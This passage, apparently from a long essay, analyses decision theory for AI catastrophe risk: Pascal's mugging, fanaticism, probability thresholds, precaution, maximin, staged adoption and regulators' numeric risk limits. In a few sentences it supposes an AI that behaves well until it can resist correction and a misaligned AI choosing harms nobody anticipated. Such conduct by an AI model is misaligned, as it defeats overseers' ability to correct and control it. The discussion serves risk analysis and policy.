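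In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned this into a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician who argued that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the value of the wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

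Pascal could have replied that bigger promises are less likely to be kept. He says this earlier, when the mugger offers money, because a man who might repay 100 livres probably doesn't have 20,000. If a promise ten times as large is at most a tenth as likely to be kept, the mugger gains nothing by raising it. But it is harder to explain why somebody with magic powers would find a quadrillion days of life so much harder to provide than a million.

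Some readers of Yudkowsky's post replied that the chances cancel out, since a wizard might just as easily kill people because someone paid. This would justify refusing to pay only if the chances cancelled almost perfectly. With 10¹⁸ days at stake, Pascal should still pay if doing so raises his chance of receiving them by more than 1 in 10¹⁸.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. The mugger asks for a pint in a pub and appeals to the minuscule chance that an everyday action could affect humanity's long-term future. By Bostrom's smallest estimate of the number of future lives, anything that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 quadrillion saves one life in expectation. Nobody can rule out that buying a particular stranger a drink would lower the risk by that much, or that it would raise it.

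### Reckless and timid theories

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that it is harder than it looks to find a theory that takes a 1% risk of extinction seriously and ignores Pascal's mugger without having other strange results.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, for 100 years at 99.8%. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

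A theory that recommends every trade is reckless, meaning that it recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one. This is nearly the same as fanaticism. If a theory rejects one of the trades, it is timid, because at that point it rejects a slight drop in probability no matter how much larger the prize becomes.

The proof follows the same steps. If a theory is not timid, some larger prize can make up for each slight drop in probability, so every trade is an improvement. A finite number of slight drops can reduce certainty to any probability above zero. If each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless. A theory can be neither timid nor reckless only if it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

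The same dilemma applies to losses. A government that was reckless about losses would accept the certainty of a famine to remove a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of extinction, provided that enough future lives were at stake. A timid government could refuse by limiting how bad it counts any outcome as being. Suppose it set the limit at 1,000 times the death of everyone now alive, or about 8.3 trillion lives. Cutting the risk of the worst outcome by one in a million would still be worth 8.3 million lives, but the cut of 1 in 10²⁰ that Bostrom's largest estimate made so valuable would be worth less than a dollar, at $10 million a life.

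Limits of this kind have odd consequences, even though they sound sensible. If there is also a ceiling on how good the universe can be, the value of helping people here depends on how much good already exists elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas point out that ending extreme poverty for hundreds of millions of people could then count for almost nothing because wonderful things had happened in distant galaxies long ago.

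In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson makes a similar point about events in ancient Egypt and concludes that fanaticism is the more plausible option, though he accepts how bad it looks. In his example, $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Fanaticism favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the malaria money would save a billion people.

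He answers that people's intuitions about low probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, many people judged an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies are good reasons to distrust anyone who dismisses a 1% risk from AI, but much weaker reasons to accept a bet at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, because rounding a probability that small down to zero may be right even though rounding down 1% is wrong.

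The arguments from distant events are also disputed. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) finds that their general principles are inconsistent with fanaticism, and that only restricted versions of those principles support it. All the remaining positions have implications that are hard to accept.

### Ignoring chances below a threshold

Another way to be timid is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. Later in the century the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, and such men don't worry about it. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended the idea in 2019 and put his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Pascal would have kept his wallet under either threshold, although Buffon's is 200 billion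 times as high as Monton's.

Monton's main argument is that people only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of bets, because gains and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough to make enough 1-in-a-quadrillion bets for that to happen. Wilkinson replies that moral decisions are different because a great many people make them, so the gains and losses do average out across the world as a whole. This reply applies better to charitable donations than to extinction, because humanity has only one future and cannot average the loss of it over many others.

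The philosopher Nick Smith argues that a rule for ignoring outcomes has to allow a small margin above zero, because nobody can measure probabilities with perfect precision. Everyone may already ignore an outcome with a probability of exactly zero. Wilkinson objects that the new limit would need a margin too, and so would each limit after that, until people could ignore everything. Smith seems to prefer a threshold that varies with the decision, which avoids a universal cut-off but no longer rules out fanaticism.

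A fixed threshold also has a partition problem, because whether a risk falls below it depends on how finely analysts divide up the possibilities. Suppose a government uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 and faces a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe. Its analysts describe 1,000 ways that the catastrophe could happen, each involving a different system, fault and country, and each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Every scenario is below the threshold, so the government ignores the entire 1% risk. If the analysts had listed the same risk as a single entry, the government would have had to act.

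Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. The government ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best, instead of checking each scenario against the threshold. It then sets aside only the extreme ends, except to break ties. With the same threshold, it would set aside roughly the ten worst of the 1,000 scenarios, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. The other 990, with a combined probability of 0.99%, would still count. Dividing the scenarios more finely would no longer lead the government to ignore the danger.

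Even the repaired rule can give different results for different periods. A danger with a probability of 1 in 50,000 a year is below the threshold, so a government that assessed the risk one year at a time could ignore it for a century. Over that century, however, the probability is about 1 in 500, well above the threshold.

Petra Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities can also be exploited through a series of trades. Suppose a disaster needs two failures, each with a 1 in 200 chance given what came before. The combined chance is 1 in 40,000, so a ministry using Buffon's threshold would sell its emergency equipment for almost nothing. If the first failure happened, the chance of disaster would rise to 1 in 200, and the ministry would pay a high price to buy the equipment back, as it could have predicted when it sold.

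### When the expected loss has no finite value

The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem that does not depend on counting future lives. He took up Posner's question of how to respond rationally to disasters whose probabilities are low and unknown. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that under certain assumptions the expected loss from such a disaster has no finite value, a result that became known as the dismal theorem.

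The theorem depends on how quickly extreme losses become rare. Suppose there is a series of possible disasters, each leaving people with half as much to live on as the one before. If each is four times as painful as the previous one but only one-eighth as likely, it adds half as much to the expected loss, so the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ..., which never exceeds 2. If each is instead eight times as painful and one-quarter as likely, it adds twice as much, so the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + ..., which grows without limit.

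Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, reduces this to one condition. The expected loss is finite only if

k + 2 − α > 0

Here k is higher when extreme poverty becomes rare more quickly, and α is higher when people mind losses more as they get poorer. The finite example has k = 2 and α = 3, which gives 1, and the infinite example has k = 1 and α = 4, which gives −1.

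Weitzman thought that disasters outside human experience tend to have infinite expected losses. People can learn how often ordinary events happen by observing them, but they see too few extreme events to rule out the possibility that probability falls only slowly as losses grow. For climate change, he drew on 22 scientific studies to suggest a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, figures that he called "wildly uncertain". There is even less past evidence for estimating the risks of AI.

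William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, accepted the mathematics but objected to the assumptions. The formula for people's dislike of poverty makes having nothing infinitely bad. If an asteroid had a 1 in 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ chance of hitting Earth and deflecting it cost $10 trillion, a society that followed the formula would pay. Real societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. He also examined historical collapses in consumption and found that the worst ones did not seem common enough to produce an infinite expected loss.

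His other objection, which is more useful for policy, is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, they should not affect how much people spend on preventing the others, even if they make the expected loss infinite. The same reasoning applies to AI catastrophes that nothing can prevent.

Weitzman avoided recommending infinite spending by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, analogous to the value of a statistical life, so his conclusions depend on how large that value is. If we count only people now alive, the loss from extinction is also finite. At $10 million each, 8.3 billion lives are worth $83 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all would therefore be worth $83 million, which might pay for a research institute but would not justify unlimited spending.

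### A 1% danger and one person's share in reducing it

Much of this dispute concerns chances smaller than anyone has claimed for an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100, among the lowest estimates any group has given, is about 1 in 260, or 38 times Buffon's threshold. Regulators in other industries act on far smaller chances. A person can therefore ignore Pascal's mugger and still think a government should take a 1% chance of catastrophe seriously. *Summary*, a forum post about one of Kosonen's papers, reports her similar view that discounting small probabilities protects against the mugger but does not undermine the case for concern about the far future.

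Tiny probabilities matter again when someone asks how much difference one person or one measure would make. Gowers was discussing what mathematicians might achieve together when he wrote that cutting the risk by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. Tsimerman had just founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers had joined its advisory panel. If 10,000 mathematicians contributed equally to that reduction, each would lower the risk by 1 in 10 million and save about 830 lives in expectation.

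One in 10 million is far below Buffon's threshold. If all 10,000 mathematicians applied that threshold to their own contributions, none of them would take part, and together they would give up more than eight million expected lives. This is the partition problem again, with the danger divided among people instead of scenarios. It makes more sense to decide about the programme of work as a whole. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting, where each voter has a very small chance of deciding the result but few people think voting is like paying the mugger.

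The comparison with voting is fair up to a point. Everybody knows how votes are counted, and under ordinary rules an extra vote cannot make its candidate lose, but safety research could increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Suppose the mathematicians' work had a 50.5% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 49.5% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by helping developers build more powerful systems sooner. The expected number of lives saved would then be about 83,000 instead of 8.3 million. If the two chances were reversed, the work would do harm in expectation.

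The size of a probability therefore matters less than where it comes from. Pascal gave the mugger 1 chance in 10 quadrillion only because he was unwilling to say zero, and no experiment could have helped him choose between that number and one a million times smaller. There is more evidence for a proposal to improve the isolation of AI tests, because four break-ins followed from an open internet connection. The proposal's effect on the chance of extinction may also be tiny and hard to measure, but engineers can at least find out whether it prevents the failures it is meant to prevent.

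### Whether continuing danger makes prevention less valuable

Bostrom's calculation assumes that if humanity escapes one catastrophe, it will survive for the next billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. If the danger continues, humanity may survive this century only to die out in the next, so preventing one catastrophe gains much less than it seems to.

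In his simplest model, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth as much as four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

Halving the risk for this century alone adds half a century to the value of the future, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. The value rises from 4 centuries to 4.5 in the first case and from 49 to 49.5 in the second. Removing one percentage point is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%. In this model, a higher risk therefore does not make prevention more valuable, and can make it less valuable, although pessimists often say that a high risk makes prevention more urgent.

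On Bostrom's smallest estimate, reducing this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. With a billion people in each century and a continuing risk of 1% per century, the same reduction would save about 1,000.

The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between inventing powerful technology and learning to manage it. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, if the danger eventually falls.

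| Length of the dangerous period | Value if the later risk is 1% per century | Value if the later risk is 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries | 160 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 centuries | 26.9 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

Prevention has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and humanity is almost completely safe afterwards. Thorstad doubts both, because the dangers come from new technology and technology will keep advancing. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support a thousandfold drop in risk. He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In that model, richer societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less need of extra consumption. But the model treats consumption, rather than technology, as the source of the danger, and assumes that societies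 spend the right amount on safety.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for example if a single authority used it to control every other threat. This possibility matters most here because humanity would then have to survive the danger from the arrival of powerful AI only once. But an authority able to stop every dangerous project on Earth would be hard to remove, so it could become a permanent dictatorship, which Greaves counts as an existential catastrophe.

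*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put the chance of surviving for a billion years either very high or very low. If there is even a 10% chance that humanity becomes safe after this century and then survives for ten million centuries, the expected future is at least a million centuries long. For the expected future to be only 100 centuries long, the chance of lasting safety would have to be 1 in 100,000. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that humanity will become safe, but they don't justify putting the chance that low.

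The reply makes the value of prevention astronomical again, but it relies on another probability that nobody can check. A government can act on a 1% risk without settling the matter. The eight million people in Gowers's calculation are already alive, and they would be worth saving even if humanity faced the same danger again in the next century.

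## Deciding when no probability can be trusted

Cost-benefit analysis needs a probability, but estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary too widely, and are too hard to check, for everybody to accept one. A government that trusts none of them still has to decide what to allow.

### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. A casino owner faces risk, because she knows how often each number on a roulette wheel comes up. John Maynard Keynes later gave examples of uncertainty, such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years, and wrote that "we simply do not know" about such things.

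In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) imagines an urn of 250 balls. Drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000, but the player doesn't know how many there are of each. Sunstein thinks the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years may be similarly unknown.

Many problems fall between these extremes. People may know only that a probability is between 1% and 5%, and a range can be enough to make a decision. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should adopt it because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

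Some economists deny that uncertainty is distinct from risk. Milton Friedman argued that we may treat people as if they gave every event a probability, because their choices imply one. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, applies this to officials, who have to choose because doing nothing about a danger is also a bet. Sunstein replies that an observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs may still face real uncertainty. Officials cannot avoid betting on how large a danger is, but their bets are not evidence of its size.

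### Weak and strong precaution

For many years, governments did little about asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. The precautionary principle is a response to cases like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The weaker, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in the United States. It calls for precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

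Under the Rio version, a government could not refuse to inspect AI developers merely because nobody had proved that their models could cause a catastrophe. The Wingspread version would require a developer to show that its model was safe, which perhaps none could do because tests before release are so unreliable.

In 2005 Sunstein objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. Suppose a government must prevent any possible risk to health, however speculative. It could not allow AI to diagnose patients, because a faulty model might kill some of them. It also could not ban the AI, because other patients might die of diseases that the AI would have caught.

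Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. This keeps the principle from contradicting itself, but it requires someone to compare the two dangers. That comparison is disputed for AI, because Bostrom would count many of today's deaths from disease and old age against any long delay.

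Sunstein also called the weak version trivial, on the grounds that everyone already accepts it. The history of asbestos suggests otherwise.

### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, so it looks like a precise form of precaution, but it can be absurdly cautious. It would require banning a technology that might bring in $2 billion a year, if the worst possible outcome was a loss of $10 million.

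The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that people should use it only under four conditions, which he based on the work of John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes nobody could accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

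He illustrates the idea with two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take the second, because an extra $50 matters little compared with being shot.

An AI catastrophe meets the third condition, and arguably the first. The second is much harder to meet. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer would give up a great deal by settling for the guaranteed minimum.

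The fourth condition excludes Pascal's mugger. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the precautionary principle, says that everyone who works on the subject seems to agree that some such condition is necessary. But Phillips-Robins objects that the condition brings probabilities back, since nobody can decide which threats are realistic enough without some idea of how likely they are.

His other objection is more damaging in practice. No pandemic policy rules out the worst pandemic, so all the policies have the same worst outcome and maximin cannot rank them. Similarly, if extinction remained possible under both strict and lax regulation of AI, maximin would give no reason to prefer strict regulation, even if it made extinction a thousand times less likely.

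Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for maximin. Sunstein now calls that example badly out of date. Probabilities that are missing today may be available in twenty years, so a precaution adopted because they are missing should have a review date.

### Sunstein's limited defence

Sunstein rejects strong precaution but defends maximin in some circumstances. In *Maximin* (2020), he warns that the rule is generally a bad one for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being, and that new technologies may also bring "miracles", the mirror image of worst cases. In his 2024 article, he argues that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is vastly worse than the other's, neither option offers far greater gains, and people don't lose too much by following the rule.

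The cost matters because there may be many possible catastrophes. A society that spent heavily to eliminate each of 20 of them, without knowing how likely any was, could have no money left to deal with a less terrible hazard that had a 90% chance. Even so, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability, including one from AI, if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He adds that these measures will help people sleep better, but that is a weak reason to impose large costs on others.

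*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two separate reasons for focusing on the worst case. People may be pessimistic because they have no precise probabilities, or they may give bad outcomes extra weight even when they have them. Better forecasts would remove only the first reason.

### A decision with invented payoffs

Suppose a government must either let AI development proceed or restrict it. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

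| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 10 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 4 | −100 |

Maximin favours restriction, because its worst outcome is −100, compared with −1,000 for proceeding. Minimax regret also favours restriction. This rule chooses the option whose largest shortfall from the best available outcome is smallest. Restricting AI falls short by 6 if AI is safe, while proceeding falls short by 900 if AI is dangerous.

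Let p be the probability that AI is dangerous. Proceeding has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 1,000p, and restricting has an expected value of 4(1 − p) − 100p. Restricting is better when 900p is greater than 6(1 − p), so when p is above 6/906, or about 0.7%.

Changing one payoff at a time shows how much depends on them.

| Payoffs | Restriction has the higher expected value if the chance of danger is above | Maximin | Minimax regret |
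|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.7% | Restrict | Restrict |
| Proceeding with safe AI yields 100 | 9.6% | Restrict | Restrict |
| Proceeding with safe AI yields 1,000 | 52.5% | Restrict | Proceed |
| Restriction reduces the loss only to 990 | 37.5% | Restrict | Restrict |

Both rules implicitly assume a probability. Maximin compares only the right-hand column of the payoffs, as someone certain of danger would. Minimax regret gives the same answer here as expected value with a 50% chance of danger. Sunstein calls it arbitrary to assume equal chances when nobody knows the odds, but a government that used minimax regret for this decision would in effect be assuming them.

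Both rules also contain an unstated judgement about the stakes. They favour restriction even in the last row, where it barely helps. A government using either rule could announce a cautious decision without explaining why it thought restriction would work or what safe AI would have been worth.

A break-even probability makes those judgements visible, and people can debate it without a precise forecast. Someone who is sure only that the chance of danger is between 1% and 5% should favour restriction in the first row and oppose it in the second. More research into the probability would help this person choose only if it moved the estimate outside that range, whereas finding out whether safe AI is worth 10 or 100 would settle the question.

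### When waiting is worth its cost

Governments can also wait. Economists use the term option value for what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. With the original payoffs and a 0.5% chance of danger, proceeding beats permanent restriction. Waiting a year for the result of a safety test would reduce the benefit of safe AI from 10 to 9, but if the test revealed a danger, the government would restrict AI and lose only 100.

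| | Expected value of proceeding now | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is irreversible, and the test always reveals danger | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Harm is irreversible, and the test reveals danger half the time | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Harm is irreversible, and the test reveals nothing | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Withdrawing AI after it does harm limits the loss to 100 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

Waiting is worthwhile in the first two rows because the harm is irreversible and useful information will arrive. If either condition fails, as in the last two rows, the government does better by proceeding. Pausing without studying the danger therefore has little value, unless people use the time to build defences. Sunstein adds that officials who lack the information to judge a danger usually can't calculate the value of waiting either.

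### Gradual adoption

A government can make different decisions for different sectors of the economy. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, which would damage every sector using it and leave some of them unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

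In simplified form, a sector should adopt the technology once the yearly gain exceeds:

chance that a disaster is coming × yearly rate at which it would arrive × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if that happens

Suppose the first two figures are 10% each and the third is 50%. A sector that would gain £1 million a year and could lose £100 million should adopt at once, because its expected loss is £0.5 million a year. If it could lose £500 million, it should wait until the chance that a disaster is coming falls below 4%, which takes about ten years without a disaster. If it could lose £2 billion, it should wait about 24 years. These figures are invented, and the example keeps each sector's gain and possible loss constant, whereas both change over time in the model.

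Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and speeding up once people are fairly sure that there will be no disaster. They also find that, after an initial period, adoption should be slower if the technology improves faster. Faster improvement makes a disaster more damaging and makes the distant future so valuable that the loss from a short delay is small by comparison. Companies will adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impossible, a government could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the chance of disaster is low enough.

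These results depend on strong assumptions. The damage has to be large and grow with the technology's abilities, and the economy has to survive the disaster, so the model does not cover extinction. In the model, every year without a disaster is also evidence of safety. That inference would be a mistake with an AI system that behaved well only until it was powerful enough to resist correction.

Most importantly, people in the model learn at the same speed however little they use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans finds in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that having regulators learn from real use instead generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner. His argument is strong when mistakes can be corrected, as when a school catches a tool's occasional wrong answer to a student, but weak when the first failure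 could be irreversible.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning and recommend capping how far a company may expand a technology by each date. The regulator revises the caps as evidence comes in, and the company may go more slowly without penalty. In their model, no other policy gives society a better guarantee against the worst case when the regulator does not know what the company will learn, or how far its interests differ from society's. The policy deals with this uncertainty about the company, but the regulator still sets the caps using an initial probability that the technology is harmful.

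### Permission in stages

A regulator could also loosen the rules for a single product in stages, as evidence comes in. Suppose a state lets an AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, doctors review the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

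These stages would reveal common errors but could miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 50, there would be an 87% chance of at least one such mistake among the first 100 patients, while a doctor could still stop it. If the rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of none among the first 500. Missing rare errors is acceptable for acne creams, because a bad prescription harms one person and the doctor can usually change it, but it would not be acceptable for software that controlled a national power grid. Some dangers, such as many AI agents reacting to one another, might not appear at all in a small trial.

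### Asking insurers to price a story

Decision-makers may also be unable to list what could go wrong. To address this, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI disasters and that a second group, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each disaster is and how much it would cost. An agency would combine and publish the results, then commission another story.

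The idea comes from terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The programme also specified the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Nothing like this has happened in any city, but insurers could work out which of their customers were in the path of the dust.

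The method corrects for relying only on past losses. Suppose AI failures have cost $1 billion a year on average, and underwriters give a newly written disaster scenario a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of costing $5 trillion. That adds $5 billion to the expected yearly loss, which someone looking only at the past would have missed. It also helps to keep the writers and underwriters separate, because underwriters may find it easier to call a frightening story unlikely if they did not write it. A detailed story can also show where somebody could have prevented the disaster, which may be more useful than the price.

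The probability is the weakest part, because the Atlanta exercise asked mainly for losses and so is a much better precedent for estimating damage than likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimates cannot be checked against reality when a disaster has not happened. Their calculations assume that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, but underwriters who had all read the same alarming articles might err in the same direction. If they overstated the chance tenfold, the story should have added $0.5 billion instead of $5 billion.

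The stories have other limits. Writers may favour dramatic or familiar disasters, and they will not think of every disaster. Terrorists could learn from what the agency published, and a misaligned AI might choose a kind of harm that nobody had written about. The method also deliberately excludes slow changes, so it would miss a gradual loss of human control. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that a government should not impose the strictest rules merely because someone has imagined the end of the world.

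A rough estimate would be enough for some decisions. If underwriters put the chance of danger at 3% and could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure would be between 1% and 9%. With the invented payoffs, any figure in that range would justify restriction if safe AI was worth 10, and proceeding if it was worth 100.

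## How governments treat rare disasters and what they ask of AI developers

Premise 7 is that some measures lower the probability of catastrophe at acceptable cost. Governments have long had to decide how much danger to accept from aircraft, reactors and factories. In several fields they have set the acceptable risk as a number, but no major AI law does so.

### Limits in aviation, nuclear power and industry

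The figures below come from the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliner systems, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals and benchmarks, and *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published in 2001.

| Field | Event | Highest tolerated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Any one system failure that would destroy the aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
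| US nuclear power | Serious damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
| US nuclear power | A person living within a mile dies soon after a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million a year |
| British industry | A worker dies | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| British industry | A member of the public dies | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| British industry | One accident kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |

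HSE regards an individual risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the limit, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

Regulators derived the aviation figure from accident records. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed, arbitrarily by their own admission, that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it. Dividing the rate equally among them gave 1 in a billion per flight hour for each.

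Engineers can check a design against this limit because they know how often its parts fail. If three independent parts each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Such calculations can still be too optimistic. Five reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years.

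An AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and developers often replace it before it has built up a long record. Testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure to give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. One machine would need more than 340,000 years to run that long, but a million copies of an AI agent could accumulate those hours in about four months. Developers may therefore learn a great deal about how agents behave in common conditions, but little about a crisis that did not occur during those months or about a model that behaves well until it can resist correction.

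We can still compare forecasts about AI with the British limits. The expert panel's median was a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Spread evenly over the years, that gives each person at least a 1 in 12,000 annual chance of dying this way. This is just inside the limit for the public, but about 80 times the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. A factory that posed this much risk would have to keep looking for ways to reduce it. However, engineers would calculate the factory's risk from equipment and accident records, whereas the AI figure is the median of a panel's opinions.

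### Three in a million before the first atomic bomb

Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might set off a reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. By her account, the scientists would have called off the Trinity test of July 1945 if the chance of such a catastrophe had been more than about three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk at that limit equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

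There are good reasons to doubt the story. Buck published it 14 years after the test, and Compton's memoir describes a stricter condition, that the bomb could go ahead only if the scientists firmly concluded it could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, wrote in 1976 that they showed ignition was impossible and never produced a probability. If Bethe was right, the scientists had no probability to compare with a limit of three in a million.

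A 1946 technical report found a wide margin of safety but recommended further work, because its argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Ord and his colleagues had the same worry about the safety argument for the particle collider.

### An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact

In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. On 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%. Within a week, new observations had reduced this to less than 0.01%.

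The estimate rose before it fell because better measurements narrowed the asteroid's range of possible paths while Earth was still inside it. If early measurements show only that an asteroid will pass somewhere within a strip 100 times as wide as Earth, and Earth lies inside the strip, the chance of impact is about 1%. If better measurements narrow the strip to 33 Earth-widths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3%. The next measurements will probably exclude Earth, and the chance will drop to almost nothing.

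Governments and space agencies had already agreed how to respond. When the chance of impact passed 1%, an international network of observatories issued a warning, and a group of space agencies began to discuss missions. Astronomers booked time on the James Webb Space Telescope. Nobody launched a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid, because almost eight years remained and astronomers would learn more long before anyone had to decide.

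A 3% chance of catastrophe from AI would not justify the same patience. Astronomers knew that more observations would settle the question and when they could make them, whereas more research on AI may leave experts as divided as before. The asteroid also became no more dangerous while they watched it. But governments could copy the practice of deciding in advance which evidence would trigger which response, so they would not have to argue about it during an emergency.

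### Unlikely disasters in American regulation

American agencies usually have to compare the costs and benefits of a major rule before they adopt it, following a White House guide called Circular A-4. They seldom apply this method to the worst disasters. In 2022 Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory assessment that tried to estimate the value of preventing bioterrorism, making a pandemic less severe or regulating misaligned AI.

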